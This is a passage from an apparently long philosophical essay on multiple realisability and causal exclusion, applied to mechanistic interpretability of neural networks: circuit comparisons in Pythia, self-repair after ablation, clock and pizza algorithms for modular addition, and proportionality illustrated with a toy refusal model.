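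Block objected that local reduction avoids the main question of what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share a pattern of connections between inputs, outputs and other internal states. He says that functionalists have no other answer, and that local reductionists can give the same one. In his view there is then a general concept of pain but perhaps no general property, just as "jade" is a useful word that doesn't name a single mineral. Kim therefore concedes enough for someone to say that two networks share a causal pattern without deciding whether that pattern is a property.

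Other critics argued that the structures would have to be very narrow. Ronald Endicott pointed out that a single brain can move functions from one area to another after damage, and Terence Horgan suggested that one person's mental states might have many realisers even at a single moment. A reduction that holds only for one individual at one time looks nothing like general science. Kim replies that the metaphysics would be the same even if research on such narrow structures were no longer worthwhile. He also doubts that brains vary so much, since neuroscientists find results that hold across a species.

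John Bickle used the gas example in his reply. A gas at a steady temperature passes through vast numbers of molecular arrangements, so its temperature has many realisers within one system over time, yet physicists still count temperature as reduced. But the reduction succeeds because one formula, average kinetic energy, covers all the arrangements, and that quantity is itself a coarse variable. Bickle's example shows that multiple realisation does not rule out reduction in principle, but it gives no reason to expect that a similar formula covers every network that copies.

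### Depth and breadth

Elliott Sober questioned the claim that higher-level explanations are better. Putnam had argued for it using the example of a wooden peg, a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side, which fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a list of what every molecule is doing would be a terrible explanation or none at all.

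*The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) replies that an explanation with more detail than people want is still an explanation. Citing the peg's green colour would be a mistake because the colour, unlike the molecules, has no effect on whether the peg fits. General explanations have breadth and detailed ones have depth. Scientists want both, and Sober thinks that no objective rule ranks them. He allows that unity counts when scientists are deciding which theory to believe, but here both accounts are true, so the only choice is how much detail to give.

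His stronger example is smoking. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that one is more dangerous. The probability of cancer given smoking is then only a weighted average:

P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A₁) · P(A₁ | smoking) + P(cancer | A₂) · P(A₂ | smoking)

The same arithmetic applies to circuits. In a hypothetical case, 70% of matching networks have a single search head and 30% have three, and disabling one search head ruins copying in 90% of the single-head networks and 10% of the three-head networks. The probability of failure across all matching networks is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That figure is wrong for both types, so anyone predicting how damage will affect a particular network should look at its circuit.

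Sober is also unpersuaded by Fodor's objection to laws that contain "or". It is a good law that water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100°C, which means at 101°C or 102°C and so on. Fodor later answered that a list of alternatives may appear in a bridge law only if it also appears in laws at its own level. Presumably the list of temperatures meets this condition and the list of monetary exchanges doesn't. Sober accepts that the cases differ but doesn't see why this should stop the physical laws, together with the list, from explaining the higher-level law.

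Anti-reductionists often say that lower-level accounts miss patterns. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A physiological account would link one way of learning the number to one sequence of muscle movements, but it would leave out the unlimited other ways the same thing could happen. Sober thinks this changes the subject, because describing a pattern is different from explaining it. He also argues that if the physical facts fix all the higher-level facts, as believers in multiple realisation usually assume, then adding the higher-level facts can't improve a prediction made from a complete physical description.

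Both points are fair, but describing the pattern is a large part of what interpretability researchers are trying to do. The full list of a network's weights determines its every output, but doesn't show which other networks would respond in the same way, or which changes to the weights would make no difference.

### What counts as a different realiser

All these arguments assume that the realisers really differ. Polger's (2024) encyclopedia entry *Multiple Realizability* requires them to be "relevantly different", and much of the recent dispute is about which differences are relevant. Lawrence Shapiro (2000) gives the example of corkscrews. A red corkscrew and a blue one do not count as two different realisations, and neither do a steel one and an aluminium one, since both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork.

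Shapiro turned this into a dilemma. If two realisers have the same causally relevant properties, there is only one realisation. If they do not, they are different kinds of thing, and the laws that hold of both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro assumes the realising properties belong to the same object as the realised property, when they may belong to its parts. For example, a whole network performs matching, and the heads that carry it out may have quite different properties in two networks that both match.

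In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related complaint about grain, arguing that philosophers describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely, and that this mismatch produces multiple realisation almost automatically. Apparent cases can also look weaker on inspection. Experimenters once redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see. But Polger reports that sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The function was therefore less similar than it first appeared, and the realisers were less different. Polger and Shapiro argued in a 2016 book that multiple realisation may be less widespread than philosophers assume, and questioned whether there is good reason to expect many more cases.

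### Relabelled networks

A very small network makes the problem precise. Take one input *x* and a hidden layer of four units. Each unit multiplies *x* by an incoming weight *w* and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight *v* and adds them up:

output = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x) + v₃·ReLU(w₃x) + v₄·ReLU(w₄x)

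Since the order of a sum doesn't matter, rearranging the units along with their weights doesn't change any output. Four different units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, so 24 different lists of weights produce networks that behave identically.

Rescaling gives infinitely many more. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c*·ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a unit's incoming weight by *c* and dividing its outgoing weight by *c* leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. A unit with *w* = 3 and *v* = 2 has an activation of 3 when *x* = 1, and adds 6 to the output. With *w* = 30 and *v* = 0.2, its activation is 30, and it still adds 6.

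If every such list counted as a separate realiser, multiple realisation would follow from arithmetic, without anyone studying a trained network. By Shapiro's test, the 24 orderings are one realiser relabelled, because nothing in the computation depends on which unit comes first. Rescaling is less clear. If the task is only to produce these outputs, rescaling is like changing steel to aluminium. But suppose noise adds 1 to the activation. The original unit now contributes 4 × 2 = 8, and the rescaled one 31 × 0.2 = 6.2. The two would also learn at different rates. A training step of size 0.01 that pushes the output upwards, by changing each weight in proportion to its effect, raises the original contribution from 6 to about 6.13 and the rescaled one from 6 to about 15. So the two units are the same realiser of "computes this function" but different realisers of "computes this function under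 noise" or "learns at this rate". Reordering the units changes neither the effect of noise nor the rate of learning.

Other pairs of networks differ in a deeper way. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Both of these networks do it:

- **Network A:** ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- **Network B:** ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A has one unit for each case where only one input is on. B counts the inputs that are on and subtracts a correction if both are. When both inputs are 1, A's units are both 0 and B's are 2 and 1, so no reordering or rescaling of A's units can match B's. If any realisers are relevantly different, these are. But the other half of Shapiro's dilemma now applies, because the only thing A and B obviously share is the task. Their outputs can differ on inputs outside it. If both inputs are ½, A gives 0 and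 B gives 1.

Multiple realisation supports a higher-level account of how networks work only if the networks differ by more than relabelling and have more in common than their answers. The two matching networks would qualify if "the token that followed the earlier match" plays the same role inside both.

### Deep learning and the study of implementation

Putnam and Fodor had to imagine most of their non-biological examples. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that neural networks are now the most plausible real examples. Critics such as Bechtel and Mundale could reply to Putnam that animals that share a mental state also share a brain area, when neuroscientists define brain areas partly by function. To extend this reply to a language model, these critics would have to define brain areas entirely by function, which would make a "brain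 area" the sort of abstract state Putnam had in mind. McGrath and Russin don't claim to have shown that any particular network realises a human capacity, which would take a more detailed technical argument.

Their main target is the common inference from multiple realisation that anyone interested in the mind can ignore how brains or networks implement it. They accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, the claim that higher-level kinds are not identical to lower-level ones. But it doesn't imply methodological autonomy, the claim that researchers can and should study the higher level without looking at the lower one.

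People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not any particular physical thing. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game with wooden pieces would learn a lot from seeing that everything in the front row is the same size and shape, since this suggests that those pieces all move in the same way. This clue is useful even though the coconuts would not have provided it.

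McGrath and Russin use this distinction against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might be "mere implementations" of symbolic rules, which psychologists could study without studying the networks. McGrath and Russin reply that even if a language model does implement something like grammatical structure, the details could still show that the structure isn't quite what linguists thought. The distinction also defeats Bechtel and Mundale's argument that multiple realisation must be false because neuroscience clearly helps psychology. That argument wrongly assumes that multiple realisation would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology. McGrath and Russin also raise the more radical possibility that purely top-down theories of the mind are bound to fail, based on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that AI has advanced more through scale and learning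 than through built-in theories of thought. They leave this open, partly because an idealised theory might still explain a capacity that it is too simple to reproduce.

Nobody wrote down a trained network's algorithm in advance, so interpretability researchers are like a person watching chess without knowing the rules. Even a researcher who cares only about the algorithm has good reason to study circuits, because they offer clues to it. The clues can mislead, since some features of a circuit will be accidents of one training run, as the colour of the pieces is in chess. Comparing circuits from several networks is one way to identify these accidental features.

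## Evidence that different circuits carry out the same computation

Before comparing circuits from two networks, researchers need to know how much circuits from the same network differ. Makou and colleagues measured this on the copying task, varying only how common the words were in the model's training text. Rare and common words produced different circuits, which many researchers would take as evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms. In further tests, Makou and colleagues found that the mechanisms were almost the same. They call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

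### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Each prompt had a five-token prefix, the token to be copied, ten unrelated tokens and then the prefix again. In four conditions, all 16 distinct tokens came from a single word-frequency band. Each of the four bands contained 703 lowercase words and had the same mix of word lengths. The fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often. The models were five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three fresh sets of prompts for each model and condition gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

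The ACDC algorithm found the circuits by testing one edge at a time. It patched in the edge's value from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replaced the repeated prefix, and deleted the edge if the output barely changed. In Pythia-1.4B, about 3% of the edges remained.

Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average and circuits from different bands by 0.366. The gap was small in all five models but statistically reliable. The low overlap within a band is more striking, because running the same procedure twice on the same kind of prompt gave quite different circuits. Only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run was just as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own.

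Different circuits can carry out the same computation when a network has redundant routes. If either of two edges is enough for the computation, ACDC can delete one but then has to keep the other. A slight difference between prompts can determine which one it keeps.

To find out what the edges specific to one band do, Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, meaning the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added one band's specific edges and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other conditions:

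transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4B this was 0.733 / 0.756, or 97%. The 70M model had the lowest figure, 81%. Edges that served only their own band would score close to zero. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

When the edges are tested on their own condition, the gains in accuracy equal, to two decimal places, the entire difference between the universal core and the full circuit. This is odd, because Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing once the more widely shared edges are in place. The test may in effect have added every edge outside the core, including many that other bands share, which would make the high transfer less surprising.

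The results for whole circuits don't have this problem. In Pythia-410M, circuits were 96% accurate on their own condition and 95% on the others, and in Pythia-1.4B the figures were 88% and 86%. In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two bands of more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

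The universal core alone recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Including edges found in at least three of the five conditions, rather than all five, recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. The larger models therefore have a common core for copying, but finding it requires including edges that are missing from some conditions.

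### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How well a circuit scores depends on which connections the experimenter leaves intact during the test. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. In an edge-level evaluation, that connection carries activity from the real prompt, and the other nine carry activity from the corrupted prompt. In a source-level evaluation, all ten carry activity from the real prompt because the head belongs to the circuit.

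Source-level scores therefore include the effect of connections that aren't in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core was about 12% accurate at the edge level and scored 85 percentage points higher at the source level. The gap was smallest in the 70M model, at 22 points. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate at the level of components or source nodes. A high score from such a study is good evidence that the right heads are in the circuit, but poor evidence for the specific connections between them.

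### How much the copying result rules out

Finding no difference between circuits is informative only if the test can detect a difference when one exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy the token that followed an earlier match or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse. The usual procedure distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and transfer efficiency between rules was about −6%.

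This shows that the procedure can detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component. It doesn't show that it could detect two subtly different ways of copying, and several of the study's limits concern cases like that:

- Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.
- ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at every token position at once, so two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions look identical.
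- Two mechanisms that send different features along the same edge also look identical.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points did appear in the transfer test. It vanished when the experimenters replaced the deleted activity with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. But using zeros is harsher and left the models from 410M parameters upwards close to chance, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to detect.

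Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, almost as often as for swaps within a band. This evidence is limited because the swaps worked best at or near the last layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. They mainly show that the model encodes its answers in the same format for rare and common words. However, the models settled on a prediction later for rare words, at 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common ones.

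On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly between bands. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a reliable advantage on their own band (1.9 points). Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task, so that part of the copying result doesn't generalise.

All 15 circuits from a given model are subgraphs of one network with one set of weights, so they need not be different realisers in the philosophical sense. Some of the variation between them is noise in ACDC, and some arises because several small subgraphs are each enough to reproduce the behaviour. Makou and colleagues say that their evidence directly supports both explanations. The evidence is also consistent with the intact model running several independent routes, but it doesn't establish that the model does so.

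### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation experiments look like better evidence for independent routes. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its value on an unrelated prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce support for the model's favoured token, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and that some researchers had suspected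 was the cause of such backups.

If a later layer takes over the job of a removed component, the network has two ways to carry out the same step. But Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that part of this self-repair comes from the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream before it produces an output. Removing a head can make the stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If the length falls from 10 to 8, every other contribution grows by a quarter. In one small model, some repair still occurred when they ablated a head so late that no other component could change its output in response, which means that no other component had taken over the head's job.

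Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, which has well-documented backups. In this task, the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

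A backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measured each head's importance before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they held the selected heads at their original outputs, much of the compensation for the removed heads disappeared.

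In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on at all. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then varied this core signal gradually instead of deleting it. For a later component *r*, they describe the contribution to the correct verdict as

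E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. It would appear to compensate for the lost signal, although it has followed the same rule throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, and only then rise.

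The measured contributions varied almost linearly with signal strength. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others reasonably well. Other smooth curves might also fit, and the components were not a random sample.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. If own = 3 and γ = −3, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone, so it would look like one of Gong and colleagues' dormant backups. Whether this is multiple realisation depends on the size of "own". If it is well above zero, the component supports the right answer even without the core, and the network has a second route. A negative slope alone shows only that the component stops opposing the right answer when the signal is gone.

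*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, while the net contribution from backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads can't fully explain it.

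### Clocks, pizzas and universality

The strongest cases for multiple realisation involve networks that were trained separately. The best understood of these involve modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the solution that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer in 2023. The transformer added numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the two angles using standard trigonometric formulas. It then computed a score for each possible answer *c*, which is highest when *c* matches the combined angle. Nearby answers also score well on a single circle, so the network used five circles turning at different speeds and added the scores.

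Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this the "clock" algorithm and described networks that used another one, the "pizza". A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 (modulo 12), and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line between 3 and 9. The line therefore identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because every such pair has its midpoint at the centre. For example, 12 and 6 share that midpoint with 1 and 7, although the two pairs have different sums. The network makes up for this by also using circles that turn at other speeds.

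The difference shows up in the score for each candidate answer *c*, where *w* is the speed of the circle:

- **Clock:** cos(*w*(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(*w*(a − b)/2)| · cos(*w*(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but only the pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran several at once.

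In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They propose that groups of neurons each narrow down the answer approximately, and the network combines the results, much as someone can identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. Beckmann and Queloz report that large language models also combine several periodic calculations to do ordinary addition. Despite these findings, the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms still matters for predicting which sums a network will answer with the least confidence.

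In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda more broadly tested universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. They trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as reorderings of a list. Every circuit the networks learned belonged to one family, but which members of the family a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Dashiell Stander and colleagues soon reported a different algorithm for networks trained on reorderings, and in 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed an account meant to unify the two. They checked it by using it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, which they couldn't do with either earlier explanation. The first two groups had examined similar networks and disagreed about the algorithm, so a claim that different networks learn the same circuits depends on whether researchers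 have described those circuits correctly.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the much wider claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network trains on images and another on text. They found that the stronger two models were, the more closely their representations matched in which items were similar, though the match between vision and language models was still far from complete. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can score higher on measures of this match merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but different networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours. Even a complete match wouldn't show that two networks compute in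 the same way, since they could use the same representation differently.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure has three steps:

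1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. These variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. Record the activations and measure how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations onto another's.
3. Check whether a network's variant is closer to its own original than to the other network.

If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If the variant is always closer to its own original, congruity is 0.

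To get a case with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. So the score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

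They then studied indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and another in Pythia models of many sizes. Congruity scores matched this division, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected.

These results support using a small network as a stand-in for a larger one from the same family. They are less conclusive about whether networks share an algorithm, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, which could affect how well their activations match. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than between two sorting algorithms. It is hard to say what algorithm those two tasks could share. The procedure also requires a circuit to start from, since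 someone has to decide which components are safe to alter.

### Several mechanisms behind one behaviour

The risk discussed so far is seeing two mechanisms where there is one, but researchers can also mistake two mechanisms for one. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt instead of one for the whole task. They identified the signals that make each attention head attend where it does, then followed those signals back to earlier components.

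The experiment used indirect object prompts with 15 different wordings and two orders of names. In one order, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name. In the other, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it is the second. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clusters according to the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's formed more clusters, according to wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already described subtle differences in GPT-2's circuits when the two names swap places.

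One of GPT-2's name-mover heads takes part in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, that feature is useless, and the head relies on more general signs of repeated structure. A diagram of only the heads would not show this difference. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model used the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language.

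This evidence does not yet meet the standard that Makou and colleagues propose for showing that there are two mechanisms. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. But the copying study is no reason to dismiss their finding, because it did not examine which features travel along an edge. A direct test would be to erase the "second item" feature from the answer token. If there are two mechanisms, performance should fall when the answer is the second name and stay much the same when it is the first.

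Beckmann and Queloz think that such mixtures are normal. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was asked for 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was around 92, others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When a model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promoted sports in general and another promoted basketball. Mechanisms can also conflict. In tests of logical inference, researchers identified a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but it could be overwhelmed by other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the content was.

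These examples don't all count against a higher-level description. The pathways for 36 + 59 do different parts of one calculation, so together they can carry out a single algorithm. Rival mechanisms are a bigger problem. Partway through training on modular addition, Nanda's network contained both a memorised table of its training examples and the circuit that rotates numbers on a circle. Both gave right answers on the training examples, but only the circuit could answer new ones. The researchers separated the two by disabling each in turn. The description "the network adds modulo 113" would have matched the network's answers to the training examples but missed that some of the mechanism behind them was a memorised table.

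### Telling one computation from several

The experiments suggest how to tell whether two circuits that appear to do the same thing carry out the same computation in different ways, or carry out different computations that have been given the same name.

| Test | One computation, realised in two ways | Two computations under one name |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the components and edges | They may differ | They may differ, or be the same with different signals |
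| Disable parts that only A uses | A may fail while B survives | A may fail while B survives |
| Run A on the inputs that B came from, if both are in one network | It still works | It fails, or works only where the two happen to agree |
| Change the same intermediate variable in both | Both outputs change as one algorithm predicts | At least one output does not |
| Try inputs unlike the original ones | Both tend to fail on the same inputs | They fail on different inputs |

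The first two tests are the most common in circuit research, but neither can establish whether different circuits carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues have good evidence from the third test, which changes an intermediate variable. This test is more demanding because the experimenter has to choose the variable and find it in each network. The variable also has to be an earlier step than the answer, so swaps near the last layer provide little evidence.

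Whether clock and pizza networks count as carrying out the same computation should depend on which variable the experimenter chooses. If it is the angle that represents a + b, replacing it should produce the same new answer in both networks, so they count as the same. If the description also includes how strongly each circle affects the answer, they count as different, because that strength varies with a − b in the pizza network but not in the clock network.

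## Choosing causes at the right level of detail

To decide whether the clock and pizza networks carry out the same computation, a researcher has to choose a variable. Proportionality is a rule for making that choice. It requires the description of a cause to include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced it in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Describing the cause as the target's being scarlet is too specific, because she would also have pecked at crimson. Describing it as the target's having a colour is too general, because she ignores blue. The proportional cause is the target's being red.

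Philosophers disagree about whether the claim about scarlet is false or only worse than the claim about red. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) attributes the first view to Yablo, while Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reports that Yablo did not make proportionality a condition of truth. Woodward thinks the scarlet claim is true but leaves out some of what the pecking depends on. An example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober supports this. Suppose Y depends on X so that Y = 6 when X is either 3 or 22. "X was 3" is more specific than necessary, but it would be absurd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6. Neural networks have many such cases. The ReLU function outputs zero for both −1 and −5, and an input of −5 still causes the zero it produces.

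### A network with four states

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn the idea into a test. A property F makes the difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

- (i) in every relevantly similar situation with F, G occurs;
- (ii) in every relevantly similar situation without F, G does not occur.

One of their examples is a drug that comes in 50 mg steps and cures patients at 150 mg or more. "More than 50 mg" fails condition (i), because 100 mg does not cure anyone. "Exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because 200 mg also works. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

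The same test applies to a toy chat model. When the model processes a request, one of its layers enters one of four states. The later layers then produce a refusal if the state is s1 or s2, and compliance if it is s3 or s4. On one request, the layer enters s1 and the model refuses.

| Proposed cause of the refusal | States with it | States without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1 refuses | s2 refuses; s3 and s4 comply | Too specific: fails (ii) |
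| s1 or s2 | Both refuse | Both comply | Passes |
| s1, s2 or s3 | s1 and s2 refuse; s3 complies | s4 complies | Too general: fails (i) |

Interchange interventions can distinguish these candidates. The model still refuses when an experimenter overwrites s1 with s2, but complies when they overwrite it with s3. An experimenter who tried only s3 would see the refusal disappear and might wrongly name s1 as its cause.

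The example makes grouping the states look too easy, because "s1 or s2" groups them by what they lead to and so trivially predicts refusal. In a real network, the researcher needs another way to identify the refusing states. If harmful requests produce s1 and s2, for instance, the researcher can describe these states as "the model has classified the request as harmful" and use that description to predict what the model will do in a fifth, untested state.

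### The two black boxes

Researchers can't sort the states of a real network one by one, because there are far too many. Dennett's *Two Black Boxes* (1992) is a fable about scientists with this problem. A wire connects two boxes. One button on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and another makes a green light flash. The scientists run a few billion trials and find no exceptions.

A blog post by jacktlab, *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, retells a later version from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*. Each button press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the string varies from press to press. The scientists can trace any one string through the circuits of box B to the light it produces. If they resend an old string, they get the same light, but nearly every string they invent produces no light. They cannot find anything that all the strings producing the red light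 have in common.

Each box contains a database of facts about the world and a program that draws inferences from them. The first button makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database, write it in English and pad the string with random bits. The second button makes it do the same with a false statement. Box B translates the statement into its own language, a Swedish version of the programming language Lisp, and checks it against its own database. Red means that the statement is true according to box B's database, and green means that it is false.

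In Dennett's example, a complete wiring diagram explains each flash, but not why all the strings from the first button produce a red flash, since those strings share no pattern of bits. Dennett concludes that nobody can explain this regularity without reading the strings as statements.

A reductionist could correctly answer that, with enough computing time, the diagrams of both boxes would show that no string from the first button can ever produce green. But describing the strings as statements also makes it possible to predict what a change to the boxes would do. If someone edits box B's database to place Dublin in Scotland, anyone who knows what the strings mean can predict that "Dublin is in Ireland" will now produce green, along with other statements that box B had inferred from it. Someone with only the diagrams would have to trace the strings again.

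The edit also shows that Dennett's explanation needs qualifying. The immediate cause of the red light is that the statement is true according to box B's database, whether or not it is actually true. Actual truth is part of the explanation because it explains why two databases built by different people agree.

### Causal exclusion

The best-known argument that higher-level properties cause nothing is Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument. In a simplified form, it has five steps:

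1. Suppose that a higher-level property M, such as an intention, causes some behaviour B.
2. Physical effects have sufficient physical causes, so some physical property P is enough to produce B.
3. M depends entirely on P but is not identical to it.
4. If P is enough to produce B, no distinct property that depends on P in this way causes B.
5. So M does not cause B after all.

In the toy model, s1 is enough to produce refusal, so "s1 or s2" seems to have nothing left to do.

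List and Menzies reject step 4 because something can be enough for an effect without causing it. Taking a contraceptive pill is enough to guarantee that a man won't get pregnant, but it makes no difference. Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory, which recorded neurons in monkeys and used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average. The exact sequence on a given occasion was enough to produce the reach, but if it had not occurred, another sequence would have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. So it was the intention, rather than the exact sequence, that made the difference.

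When a higher-level cause M makes the difference to B, it excludes its realiser as a cause if B would still occur in at least some of the nearest situations where M has a different realiser. List and Menzies call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. The toy model meets this condition because it still refuses when s2 replaces s1.

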